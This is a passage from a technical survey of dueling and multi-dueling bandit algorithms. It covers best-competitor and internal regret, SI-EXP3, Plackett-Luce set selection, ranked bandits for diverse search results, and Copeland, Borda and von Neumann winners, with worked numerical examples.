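For pairs without item 1, best-competitor regret equals average regret, because item 1 is the strongest opponent of both items. For pairs with item 1, best-competitor regret is 0.036 lower, because item 1 is compared with item 2, which beats it only 42.9% of the time, instead of with itself, which would be a tie. As a result, the pair (2,3) has lower average regret than (1,4) but slightly higher best-competitor regret.

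Under the row condition, a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The pair (1,2) then always has zero regret, because item 1 is the strongest opponent of every other item and item 2 is the strongest opponent of item 1. If there are no ties, it is the only pair with zero regret.

Unlike a self-duel, the duel between items 1 and 2 also keeps providing information. The learner can compare them forever without adding regret, and it would detect a change in users' preferences between them. It adds regret when it checks whether item 3 or item 4 would be a better partner for item 1.

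Algorithms designed for weak regret never stop making such checks. Under Winner Stays, once item 1 is far ahead, its duels with items 3 and 4 add an average best-competitor regret of 0.028 per round, or about 284 over 10,000 rounds. Under Beat the Winner Reset, the average is 0.048 per round.

### Regret for every possible swap

To reduce best-competitor regret, a learner has to compete with a replacement that depends on the other item, rather than with one fixed item. The best replacement is item 1 when the other item is 3, but item 2 when the other item is 1.

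Internal regret, a concept from the theory of repeated games, is measured separately for each replacement of one item with another. In an ordinary bandit where some items may be unavailable, the internal regret for the swap i → j counts only the rounds in which the learner chose item i while item j was available. It equals the learner's total loss in those rounds minus the total loss it would have had by choosing j.

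In the earlier example with losses of 1, 2 and 3, the learner chose item 1 in the first half and item 3 in the second, with item 2 available throughout, and had zero external regret. The internal regret for the swap 3 → 2 is T/2, because item 2 would have saved 1 in each round of the second half. For 1 → 2 it is −T/2. The external regret against item 2 is the sum of these two numbers, which is zero, so it does not reveal the mistake in the second half.

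The external regret against an item is the sum of the internal regrets for all swaps to that item. If every internal regret is below some limit, every external regret is below K times that limit. Low external regret doesn't guarantee low internal regret, as the example shows. If the items' average losses are fixed, low internal regret also guarantees low ordering regret. The tighter bounds that Nguyen and Mehta later proved for unavailable items apply to external regret, so they don't solve this problem.

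### SI-EXP3

Gaillard and colleagues' algorithm, SI-EXP3, keeps internal regret low even if an adversary chooses both the losses and the available items. It is based on EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that gives each option a weight and shrinks it exponentially as the option's estimated losses add up. In SI-EXP3, the options are "experts", one for each swap i → j, so there are 12 experts for four items and 9,900 for 100 items. Each expert recommends the learner's own probabilities, but with all of item i's probability moved to item j.

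Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm ignores experts whose item j is unavailable and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It finds probabilities p for the items that equal the weighted average of what the experts recommend.
3. It draws an item from p, observes the loss and divides it by the probability of having chosen that item.
4. It charges each expert the estimated loss of that expert's version of the probabilities. An expert that it ignored in step 1 gets the learner's actual loss.

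The second step is circular, because the experts' recommendations are themselves changes to p. If q(i → j) is the weight of an expert, the equation to solve is

p = the sum, over all swaps i → j, of q(i → j) × (p with i's probability moved to j).

This amounts to a balance condition. For each item, the probability that the swaps move away must equal the probability that they bring in:

p(i) × (the sum of q(i → j) over the other items j) = the sum of p(j) × q(j → i) over the other items j.

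Suppose there are three items, with weights of 0.4 on each of the swaps 2 → 1 and 3 → 1, 0.1 on each of the reverse swaps, and almost nothing on the rest. The condition for item 2 is 0.4 × p(2) = 0.1 × p(1), and the condition for item 3 is the same with p(3) in place of p(2). Items 2 and 3 therefore each have a quarter of item 1's probability, so the probabilities are 2/3 for item 1 and 1/6 each for items 2 and 3.

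Because p is the average of the experts' recommendations, the learner's expected loss in each round equals the experts' average loss. EXP3's weights keep this average close to the loss of the best expert over the whole game, so no swap could have reduced the learner's loss by much, and the expected internal regret for every swap is at most 2√(2TK log K).

An earlier method by Blum and Mansour combines K ordinary bandit algorithms. Its bound for internal regret is about K times larger than SI-EXP3's, and its bandit version doesn't allow for unavailable items. SI-EXP3 runs a single copy of EXP3, but Gaillard and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that solving for p takes on the order of K³ operations per round. For 100 items, that is about a million operations.

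### Two learners that avoid each other's items

For duels, Gaillard and colleagues use Sparring SI-EXP3, which runs one copy of SI-EXP3 on each side. The left learner picks first, from all items that have at least one allowed opponent. The right learner then picks from that item's allowed opponents. When repeats are banned, the right learner cannot pick the left learner's item in that round.

In the four-item example, suppose the left learner plays item 1. The right learner loses 57.1% of the time with item 2, 66.7% with item 3 and 80% with item 4, so it learns to play item 2. The left learner then loses 42.9% of the time. If the left learner switched to another item, the right learner could play item 1, and the left learner would lose more often. The learners therefore settle on the pair (1,2).

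The proof that regret stays low has three steps. First, reciprocity splits best-competitor regret into two halves, one for each learner. The left learner's half depends on how much less often it would have lost with the best allowed replacement. Second, in any given round, this difference belongs to one particular swap. The proof adds up the internal regret for every swap to a better item, whether or not that item was the best replacement in the round. Under the row condition, a better item never loses more often than a worse one, so the extra terms are never negative and the sum can only be too high. Finally, there are at most K² swaps for each learner, and each has internal regret of at most 2√(2TK log K). The expected best-competitor regret is therefore at most

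2K²·√(2TK log K).

With 10 items, the bound is about 1,357√T. Best-competitor regret can't exceed 1/2 in any round, so the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 7.4 million. With four items, the bound is about 107√T. In the running example, a learner that played the worst pair, (3,4), in every round would satisfy it for about the first 209,000 rounds.

The bound is so large partly because it counts swaps in both directions, although only swaps to better items matter. Counting only those replaces K² with K(K − 1)/2 and reduces the 7.4 million rounds to about 1.5 million. Even then, the bound for 10 items is about 48 times as large as Versatile-DB's bound for average regret with self-duels. Gaillard and colleagues call their result order-optimal, but this refers only to its growth with T. They leave open whether a learner could achieve logarithmic growth for a fixed matrix.

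### When the left item restricts the right one

The proof also has a gap, which matters for some sets of allowed pairs. SI-EXP3's guarantee assumes that the losses of all items are fixed before the learner draws one. In the sparring version, the right learner picks its item after the left learner, from a list that depends on the left learner's choice. So the left learner can do well by choosing a poor item that can't be paired with strong ones.

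Suppose the only allowed pairs are (1,2), (2,4) and (3,4). If the left learner picks item 1, it always faces item 2 and loses 42.9% of the time. If it picks item 3, it always faces item 4 and loses 33.3% of the time. Item 2 loses 57.1% of the time once the right learner has learned to pick item 1 against it, and item 4 loses even more often. The left learner therefore settles on item 3, and the resulting pair is (3,4).

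This pair has a best-competitor regret of 0.042, because item 2 beats item 4 more often than item 3 does. The pair (1,2) has zero regret. The learner's regret grows in proportion to T, so the theorem can't hold for every set of allowed pairs.

If the only rule is that the two items must differ, every other item can be compared with item 1. No inferior item is shielded from that comparison, so the learners still settle on (1,2). The problem also doesn't arise when the learner can pick any two available items, including the same one twice, because the left learner's choice then doesn't affect which items the right learner can pick.

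### Items in categories

A site may also want its two suggestions to be of different kinds, such as an action film and a documentary. It can allow only pairs from different categories. Suppose items 1 and 2 are action films and items 3 and 4 are documentaries. The best-competitor regrets are:

| Pair | Best-competitor regret |
|---|---|
| (1,3) | 0 |
| (2,3) | 0.033 |
| (1,4) | 0.067 |
| (2,4) | 0.100 |

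The zero-regret pair contains the best film of each kind. With more than two categories, it contains the best item overall and the best item from all the other categories, so the learner also identifies which two categories have the best items. The order in which the two learners pick does not cause a problem here, because every item outside item 1's category can face item 1, and the other items in item 1's category face the same opponents as item 1 but do no better against them.

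### Simulations

Gaillard and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with different items in every duel. They compared it with Sparring UCB, in which both learners use an ordinary algorithm that picks the item with the highest optimistic estimate.

In the first simulation, each item had a random score, and the scores determined the winning probabilities as in the Plackett-Luce model. One test had 4 items and another had 30, with five runs. Sparring UCB had lower regret than Sparring SI-EXP3 in both. However, Sparring UCB has no guarantee for duels, and Gaillard and colleagues don't know whether its regret could grow in proportion to T in the worst case. For 30 items, Sparring SI-EXP3's bound gives no useful limit on regret until about 2.6 billion rounds, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer it in a game of realistic length.

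The second simulation was meant to represent categories in which one missing item makes the others less attractive, as when one season of a television series is unavailable. In each round, a random item was missing, and the scores of all the others depended on which one it was. With four items, they were:

| Missing | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
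| Item 2 | 4 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 4 | – | 2 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |

Sparring SI-EXP3 did much better here. Every item has the scores 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so a learner that ranks items by their average results can't tell them apart. SI-EXP3 can do better because the set of active experts depends on which item is missing.

This test shows that the algorithm can handle preferences that depend on availability, which the theorem doesn't cover. It provides little evidence about categories, since the learner could pick any two different available items. Gaillard and colleagues didn't compare their method with standard dueling algorithms, which they considered unsuited to the restriction.

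### Is a zero-regret pair a good pair?

Gaillard and colleagues describe the target as the best pair. A few small examples, which aren't from their paper, show when this description fits.

If three items have P(1,2) = 0.9 and P(1,3) = P(2,3) = 0.6, the ranking is 1, 2, 3, but the zero-regret pair is (1,3), because item 3 beats item 1 40% of the time and item 2 beats item 1 only 10% of the time. The pair (1,2) has a regret of 0.15. The theorem doesn't apply here because the matrix violates the row condition.

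The choice of (1,3) may still be sensible. Suppose half of all users rank the items 1, 2, 3, another 40% rank them 3, 1, 2, and 10% rank them 2, 1, 3. These rankings produce the same matrix. The pair (1,3) then includes the favorite item of 90% of users, while (1,2) includes the favorite of only 60%.

If the items beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, there may be no pair with zero regret. Suppose item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, each with probability 0.6. Every item has an opponent that beats it 60% of the time, so every pair has a regret of (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.1, and all learners do equally badly by this measure.

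The opposite happens if the four-item example allows only the pairs (1,4) and (2,3). Each item has a single allowed opponent, so both pairs have zero regret, although their average regrets are 0.150 and 0.119. The learner cannot tell which pair is better, because it can never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other. If items 2 and 3 had scores of 300 and 200 instead of 3 and 2, the win probabilities would not change.

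This justification doesn't apply when the allowed pairs change from round to round. A learner may have established that items 1 and 2 are each better than items 3 and 4, and then reach a round that allows only (1,2) and (3,4). Both pairs have zero best-competitor regret, because the measure changes one item at a time and so never counts the benefit of replacing both. Comparing the average regret of each allowed pair would favor (1,2), which has 0.036 compared with 0.233 for (3,4).

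### The two best items or the most useful pair

Even with no cycles and no unusual restrictions, the two strongest items may be a poor choice if they appeal to the same people. Suppose 60% of users want item A or its near-copy A′, and like the two equally, while 40% want item B. Item A ties with A′, and each beats B 60% of the time. The pair (A, A′) has zero best-competitor regret and zero average regret, while (A, B) has 0.05 of each. But (A, B) includes an item that suits every user, and (A, A′) does so for only 60% of them. Weak regret is zero for both pairs, so it doesn't rank (A, B) higher either.

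No other regret measure based on the preference matrix can fix this, because a different group of users can produce the same matrix. Suppose each user has a fixed ranking drawn from a Plackett-Luce model with scores of 3 for A, 3 for A′ and 2 for B. A and A′ again tie, and each beats B 60% of the time. But A is now the favorite of 37.5% of users, A′ of another 37.5% and B of 25%. The pair (A, A′) includes the favorite of 75% of users, while (A, B) includes the favorite of only 62.5%. A learner that gets one duel per user can't distinguish the two groups, so it can't determine which pair is more useful.

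The learner needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as several duels from the same user or a record of users who wanted neither item. *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, 2008) uses the second kind. In its model of web search, each user finds some documents relevant, reads the results from the top and clicks on at most one. The goal is for as many users as possible to click on something. A search for "jaguar" might come from someone interested in cars or in animals, so five pages about cars could get clicks from fewer users than a mixture would.

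Their Ranked Bandits Algorithm runs a separate bandit learner for each position on the page. Each learner gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks on the document it picked. If the second learner picks the document that is already in first place, the algorithm shows an arbitrary other document instead, and that learner gets no reward. The second learner's rewards therefore come only from users who passed over the first document. The algorithm finds the more useful pair for both groups of users above. In the first group, if A is in first place, A′ gets no clicks in second place and B gets clicks from 40% of users, so the second learner chooses B. In the second group, if users click only on their favorite, A′ gets more clicks than B, so the second learner chooses A′.

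Filling the positions one at a time doesn't always produce the best set. Suppose documents Y and Z each suit 49% of users, with no overlap, and document X suits 50%, half from Y's users and half from Z's. X goes first because it suits the most users. Adding Y or Z brings the total to 74%, but Y and Z together would suit 98%.

Radlinski and colleagues prove that the expected number of clicks is at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best set would get, minus a term that grows as √T. For a page with two positions, their proof gives 75%. The guarantee holds even if users' interests change over time. When the page can be any length, finding the best set is NP-hard, even if the learner knows which documents suit which users. No efficient method can then guarantee more than 63% unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

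In simulations with 20 users, 50 documents and five positions, the algorithm attracted more clicks than a fixed list of the documents that were relevant to the most users, which is equivalent to showing the top two items. A simpler method, which tries every document 1,000 times in each position and then always shows the winner there, came close to the best possible result. However, it needed 250,000 rounds of exploration and can't adjust if interests change. *Ranked Bandits in Metric Spaces* extends the first algorithm to large collections by using the similarity between documents, so the learner doesn't have to test each one separately.

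## Choosing more than two items

Most search pages and shop windows show more than two items at once. In the version of the problem for these settings, called a multi-dueling or battling bandit, the learner shows a set of m items in each round and sees which one the user picks, or sometimes the user's top few items in order. Much of the work assumes the Plackett-Luce model, in which each item has a score and wins with probability equal to its score divided by the set's total.

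The learner's goal depends on which sets it may show. If it may repeat an item or show fewer than m, it can eventually show only the best item, much like a self-duel. If it must show m different items, it has to find a set of good ones.

### Pairwise results from one winner

Suppose the learner shows items 1, 2 and 3 of the running example, which have scores of 4, 3 and 2. In 900 rounds, they win about 400, 300 and 200 times. Among the 700 rounds that item 1 or item 2 wins, item 1 wins 400, a fraction of 0.571, which equals P(1,2). Among the 500 rounds that item 2 or item 3 wins, item 2 wins 300, a fraction of 0.6, which equals P(2,3).

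The learner can therefore count a win for item 1 as two duel wins, one over item 2 and one over item 3. This technique, called rank-breaking, needs only one tally per pair. With 100 items and sets of ten, there are 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion sets. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves that Hoeffding's inequality holds for these tallies even if the learner chooses each set based on earlier results. For each pair, a round counts as a duel if one of the two items won it.

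Rank-breaking relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the second Beethoven recording in Debreu's example takes listeners only from the first, Debussy has a 3/5 share and each Beethoven recording has 1/5. Rank-breaking would then estimate that Debussy beats either Beethoven recording with probability 3/4, when the true probability is 3/5. Playing more rounds would not correct this error.

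### Why larger sets hardly help

Saha and Gopalan's learner has to find an item that the best one beats by a gap of less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If it sees only winners, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case is at least of order

(K/ε²) · log(1/δ).

The size of the set doesn't appear in this bound, which has the same order as the bound for duels. A larger set tests more items at once, but each one wins less often.

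Suppose there are 100 nearly equal items, and telling two of them apart takes n rounds in which one of the two wins. A knockout tournament of duels has 99 matches, so it takes 99n rounds. With sets of ten, the learner needs only eleven groups, ten for the original items and one for the winners. But any two items in a group of ten together win only a fifth of its rounds, so each group takes 5n rounds and the total is 55n. Even a single group of 100 would take 50n rounds.

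Saha and Gopalan's algorithm Divide-and-Battle runs this kind of tournament and keeps the most frequent winner of each group. A larger group has more items that could win most often by luck, so the bound contains log(m/δ) instead of log(1/δ). If the learner may also show fewer than m items, it can use Halving-Battle, which keeps the better half of each group and matches the lower bound. They conjecture that the extra log m is unavoidable when every set must have exactly m items.

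Larger sets do help when one item is far better than the rest. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), Saha and Gopalan give a bound on the number of rounds that is proportional to the average of the m highest scores, with the best item's score set to 1. In the four-item example, this average falls only from 0.875 for pairs to 0.625 for all four items. But if one item has a score of 1 and 99 others have 0.01, it falls from 0.505 for pairs to 0.109 for sets of ten, which reduces the bound to about a fifth, apart from logarithms. This is because the best item wins 92% of the rounds in any set of ten that includes it, and each win is evidence against nine other items.

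### Seeing the top few places

A tasting panel can do more than name a favorite. If the learner sees the first r places of each ranking, the number of rounds falls to order

(K/(rε²)) · log(1/δ),

and Saha and Gopalan's algorithms achieve this apart from logarithmic factors. In a set of ten, a winner alone gives nine pairwise results. The top five places give 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 35, because each ranked item beats everything below it. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same division by r when the learner has to rank all K items.

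### Sets that can shrink to one item

The pattern is similar for regret. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, measure regret as how far the average score of the items shown falls below the best item's score. The learner may show from one to m different items, so it has zero regret only when it shows the best item alone. In the worst case, regret is at least of order K log T for any m if the learner sees only winners, and at least of order (K/r)·log T if it sees the top r places.

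Their algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, matches these rates by combining rank-breaking with RUCB's optimistic estimates. It starts with an item that could still beat all the others. It then repeatedly compares each remaining item's estimates against the items already in the set and adds the item whose lowest estimate is highest, so each new item is a strong opponent for the rest. It stops at r + 1 items, which is enough to make full use of a ranking of r places. When the feedback names only the winner, r is 1, so the algorithm never shows more than two items.

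Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, give the learner more information: the result of a separate duel between every two items in the set. The learner may again show fewer than m items, and the regret is the best item's average gap over the items shown. The paper assumes hidden utilities with a linear link. Its algorithm, MultiRUCB, treats any item that could still beat all the others as a candidate, and chooses a set as follows:

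- If there is only one candidate, it shows that item alone.
- If there are several and they fit in a set of m, it shows them all.
- If there are more than m, it includes its current favorite with probability 1/2 and fills the remaining places with random candidates.

The main term of the regret bound is log T multiplied by (m + 1)/(m − 1) and by a factor that depends on the gaps. The ratio is 3 for duels, 1.67 for sets of four and close to 1 for very large sets, so larger sets reduce this term by at most a factor of three. This is a small gain given that a set of 16 produces 120 pairwise results per round. The proof counts only one useful result for a round in which all the candidates fit in the set, because only two may be left. In tests with 24 search rankers and sets of up to 8 or 16, MultiRUCB had lower regret than three earlier methods.

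In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) let the learner put the same item in more than one of the m places, but show it only the winner. An item's chance of winning is the same as if we drew two of the places at random and ran a single duel between the items in them. They use this choice rule instead of the Plackett-Luce model.

The MetaDueling method takes two items from any ordinary dueling algorithm and fills the m places with copies of them. Suppose m is 4, and the set has two copies each of items 1 and 2. Two randomly drawn places hold different items two thirds of the time. Otherwise, they hold copies of the same item, which is equally likely to be item 1 or item 2. Item 1 therefore wins with probability 1/6 + 2/3 × 0.571 = 0.548. Its gap shrinks from 0.071 to 0.048, but item 1 is still the better item. For any m, copying multiplies every gap by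 the same factor, which is never below one half. When m is odd, a coin toss decides which item gets the extra copy.

The dueling algorithm can use these results as if they came from duels. With Versatile-DB, both of that algorithm's guarantees carry over with larger constants. The expected average regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 against an adversary, and of order log T times the sum of 1/d(i) for fixed preferences. Both rates match lower bounds, and neither depends on m. The same item must be the Condorcet winner throughout, even against an adversary. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that showing only two distinct items may waste the larger set. The loss is small under their choice rule, since each round amounts to one duel, but it could be considerable under the Plackett-Luce model with a dominant item.

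They also give an algorithm for finding the item that does best against a random opponent, which is a different target. It first treats preferences as fixed, then switches permanently to a method designed for an adversary if the results for any pair drift too far from its early estimates. Its regret against an adversary grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T.

### Exactly m different items

All these guarantees lead the learner toward showing one item, alone or in several copies. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, object that this is unrealistic for a system that must fill a page.

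Saha and Gopalan had already studied a learner that must show exactly m different items and sees a full ranking of them. Its regret is the average score of the m best items minus the average score of the items shown. If m is 3 in the running example, the best set averages 3, while items 1, 2 and 4 average 2.67, so showing them adds 0.33. The lowest achievable regret is of order

log T · (K − m) / (m × gap),

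where the gap is the difference in score between the m-th and the next-best item.

Their algorithm, Rec-MaxMin-UCB, reaches this rate by looking for the best item, then the second best, and so on until it has m. From then on it shows these items, but if another item might still belong among them, it tries that item in place of the weakest, which keeps the regret of each test low. In the example, item 4 would replace item 3 and never item 1.

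A full ranking of two items is a duel, so this result also covers the choice of two different items. If the second- and third-best scores differ, (1,2) is the only pair with zero regret, whether we measure regret by average score or by the strongest allowed opponent. For a fixed matrix, the two measures then differ by at most a constant factor. Logarithmic best-competitor regret is therefore possible under the Plackett-Luce model when any two different items may be shown. Gaillard and colleagues' question remains open for more general matrices.

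When the learner sees only winners, Saha and Gaillard guarantee square-root regret for the same target. In their model, the user can also pick nothing, and this option has a score of 1. If users pick item 1 four times as often as nothing, its score is 4. The learner uses rank-breaking to estimate these odds and shows the m items with the highest optimistic scores. Its regret is at most of order

θ_max^(3/2) · √(KT log T),

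where θ_max is the highest score. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first factor is 8. If users picked nothing a hundred times less often, θ_max would be 400 and the factor 8,000, because the learner would rarely see an item lose to the "nothing" option. A second version of the algorithm chooses its reference item adaptively, which removes this factor in long games.

A more lenient target is for the chosen set to include the best item. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) requires the items in the set to be distinct but counts no regret as long as the best one is among them. This extends weak regret to larger sets.

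### When a weak item improves the set

The m best items aren't always the best set if what matters is the item the user ends up with. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, value a set by the expected score of the user's pick, which is the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. For sets of three in the running example:

| Set | Expected score of the pick |
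|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 29/9 = 3.22 |
| Items 1, 2 and 4 | 26/8 = 3.25 |
| Items 1, 3 and 4 | 21/7 = 3.00 |
| Items 2, 3 and 4 | 14/6 = 2.33 |

Item 4 is a better third item than item 3 because it draws fewer users away from items 1 and 2. This ranking makes sense if users pick item 3 by mistake, as someone might when choosing software after a noisy test. If users pick item 3 because they like it best, replacing it with item 4 would leave them worse off.

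For sets of exactly m items, with m at most K/4, any algorithm's regret against the best set grows at least as fast as √(KT) in the worst case. Bengs and Hüllermeier's algorithm comes within a factor of √(log T) of this bound. It draws random values from around its current estimates, because optimistic estimates would tend to leave out weak items that belong in the best set. If the learner may choose the size of the set, the best choice is again the best item alone, and regret can grow as slowly as log T.

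### Different items and changing rewards

*m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi and Papini, 2026) also requires the learner to choose exactly m different items, but lets an adversary set each item's reward between 0 and 1 in every round. The rewards act as Plackett-Luce scores. The learner sees the winner and the set's total reward, as when a shop knows which product a customer clicked and how much the page earned. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best fixed set.

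The algorithm credits the winner with the total reward. Suppose three items have rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 0.9, and the first item wins 4/9 of the time, so its average credit is 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, which is its reward. As in Versatile-DB, the algorithm also divides each credit by the item's chance of being shown.

How fast regret must grow depends on what the learner sees, as the following rates show, leaving out constants and logarithms:

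| The learner sees | Regret |
|---|---|
| The reward of every item shown | √(mKT) |
| The winner and the total | m√(KT) |
| Only the total | m^(3/2)·√(KT) |
| The winner and its reward, but not the total | T |

For sets of nine, the factors in front of √(KT) in the first three rows are 3, 9 and 27. In simulations with ten items and sets of four, regret increased in the same order.

The result in the last row holds for sets of at least three items, chosen from a pool at least twice the size of the set. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini prove it by constructing two reward patterns that look identical to the learner but have different best sets. Saha and Gaillard's learner can learn from winners alone because its scores are fixed. Akash and colleagues can use winners alone against an adversary because they measure regret in winning probabilities and assume that one item is always best.

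An adversary also makes Bengs and Hüllermeier's target much harder. If the value of a set is the expected reward of the winner, and the learner sees only the winner and its reward, the worst-case regret still grows as √T but increases exponentially with m. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini get their best upper bound by treating every set as a separate arm. With 20 items and sets of five, there are 15,504 arms, and the bound is not useful until about a million rounds.

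## Preferences with no best item

If the items beat one another in a cycle, no item beats all the rest. Every pair may also have the same positive regret, in which case looking for the best pair doesn't help. The learner needs a different target, and common targets can lead it to different items.

### Where cycles come from

Averaging consistent rankings can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example with three groups of users. Suppose Ana ranks pizza first, then sushi, then curry. Ben's order is sushi, curry, pizza, and Carla's is curry, pizza, sushi. Pizza then beats sushi, sushi beats curry, and curry beats pizza, each with probability 2/3, because a different two of the three people prefer the winner in each comparison.

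Consistent rankings can't produce a stronger cycle of three items than this, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The test matrices described earlier, in which three items beat one another in a cycle 90% of the time, can't come from averaging users with consistent rankings. They could come from individuals whose own choices form a cycle. If Ana compares apartments on rent, size and location, and always picks the one that is better on at least two of the three, her choices can form the same cycle every time.

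Cycles can also arise when everyone agrees about quality. Suppose three search rankers return results whose quality varies from query to query. The first scores 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Each ranker's three scores are equally likely, and the rankers' scores are independent. All three rankers average 5, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Mathematicians call this a set of nontransitive dice.

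### How often there is no Condorcet winner

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues tested the Condorcet assumption on 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, each of which sorts pages by a single feature, such as PageRank. They ran 400,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair, with clicks simulated from experts' relevance ratings, and drew 10,000 random subsets of each size. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew, and the full set of 136 had none.

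This result came from simulated users who wanted general information about a broad topic and tended to keep reading after they found a relevant page. When the simulated users were looking for one particular page, or examined every result perfectly, the full set had a Condorcet winner. The data therefore show that cycles are plausible in search, but they don't show how common cycles are among real users.

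Running an algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner is risky when there may not be one. RUCB looks for an item that could still beat all the others, and in a cycle it eventually rules out every item. On a set of five of these rankers that had no Condorcet winner, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Three replacements

Suppose 20 users rank four items as follows: nine rank them B, D, A, C, another nine rank them C, D, A, B, and two rank them A, B, C, D. The preference matrix is then:

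| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Every item loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each of the following always exists:

- A Copeland winner is an item that beats the most opponents.
- A Borda winner is an item with the highest average probability of beating the others, or equivalently the best chance against a random opponent.
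- A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the items. If the learner draws an item from this lottery, it beats any fixed opponent with probability at least 1/2.

| | Opponents beaten | Average chance of winning | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.400 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 0.517 | 80% |
| C | 1 | 0.483 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.600 | 10% |

A and B are the Copeland winners, D is the Borda winner, and the lottery mostly picks B.

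A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. In a lottery over a three-item cycle like this, each item's probability is proportional to the gap between the other two. The gap between D and A is 0.4, and the other two gaps are 0.05, so A, B and D have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Against D, this lottery wins with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. It also wins half the time against A and B, and 54% of the time against C.

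In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced this target and treated the matrix as a game to prove that it always exists. Two players each secretly choose an item, and the player whose item wins the duel wins the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a best random strategy, and because the game is the same for both, that strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, the strategy always picks it.

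The choice between Copeland and Borda matters in practice. In the subsets of the Microsoft rankers, a Copeland winner was also a Borda winner only 51% of the time. The lottery included a Copeland winner in 99.9% of cases and a Borda winner in 78%. Among more than a million subsets, Dudík and colleagues found no lottery that needed more than five items, and the vast majority used one or three.

### Margins, copies and compromises

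The main argument for Copeland is that it agrees with the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Borda may not, as in this extension of the earlier matrix with a poor copy, where item 4 is now a duplicate of item 3:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
| Item 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.733 |
| Item 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.300 |
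| Item 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

Item 1 beats every other item, but item 2 is the Borda winner because it beats the two weak items more often than item 1 does. Without item 4, items 1 and 2 would tie with Borda scores of 0.65. Anyone who can add weak items to the list can therefore change the Borda winner.

Adding a copy of an item can also change the Copeland winner. If pizza beats sushi, sushi beats curry and curry beats pizza, each dish has one win. If we add a second, identical pizza, curry beats both pizzas and becomes the only Copeland winner. The lottery changes only by splitting pizza's probability between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major advantage, especially when a learner chooses among a huge number of decision rules, many of which may be identical.

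The Copeland count also leaves out margins. In the example with 20 users, A is a joint Copeland winner because it narrowly beats B and C, even though 18 of the 20 users prefer D to A. Small changes in preferences can also affect the count. If two of the users who prefer A to B changed their minds, B would beat every other item.

Borda's choice, D, is a compromise. It is nobody's favorite, but 18 users rank it second. B, which the lottery picks 80% of the time, is the favorite of nine users and the last choice of another nine. D is probably better for the group if users strongly dislike their last choice, while B is better if they care only about getting their favorite. The duels don't measure how strong these preferences are.

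A lottery is also no use to a company that must make one permanent choice, such as which product to manufacture. A search engine can use one more easily because it can draw a new ranker for each query. But the guarantee holds only on average, and a particular user may still get A.

### Learning a Copeland winner

Copeland regret measures how many fewer opponents the chosen items beat than a Copeland winner does, as a share of all opponents. In the example with 20 users, playing D against itself adds 1/3 per round if we average the regret of the two chosen items.

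Zoghi and colleagues give two algorithms for this target. The first, Copeland Confidence Bound, adapts RUCB. It picks an item that, by its optimistic estimates, could still beat the most opponents, then pairs it with an opponent whose match with that item is still undecided, preferring opponents that have clearly beaten the item before. If a Copeland winner loses to two items, three defeats are enough to show that an item is not a Copeland winner, so the algorithm keeps a short list of strong opponents for each item. When there are few Copeland winners and each has few defeats, regret is of order K² + K log T for a fixed preference matrix.

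With 200 items, and ignoring constants, the K² term is larger than K log T until about 10⁸⁷ rounds. The second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, avoids this term by turning the problem into an ordinary bandit problem. To test an item, it picks a random opponent, duels the two until it is clear which is better, and records a payoff of 1 if the item is better and 0 if not. The item's average payoff is the share of opponents it beats. The algorithm's regret is of order K log K · log T, but it can waste many duels on near-ties that don't affect the answer. In simulations, the first algorithm did better with five rankers and the second with 500 artificial items.

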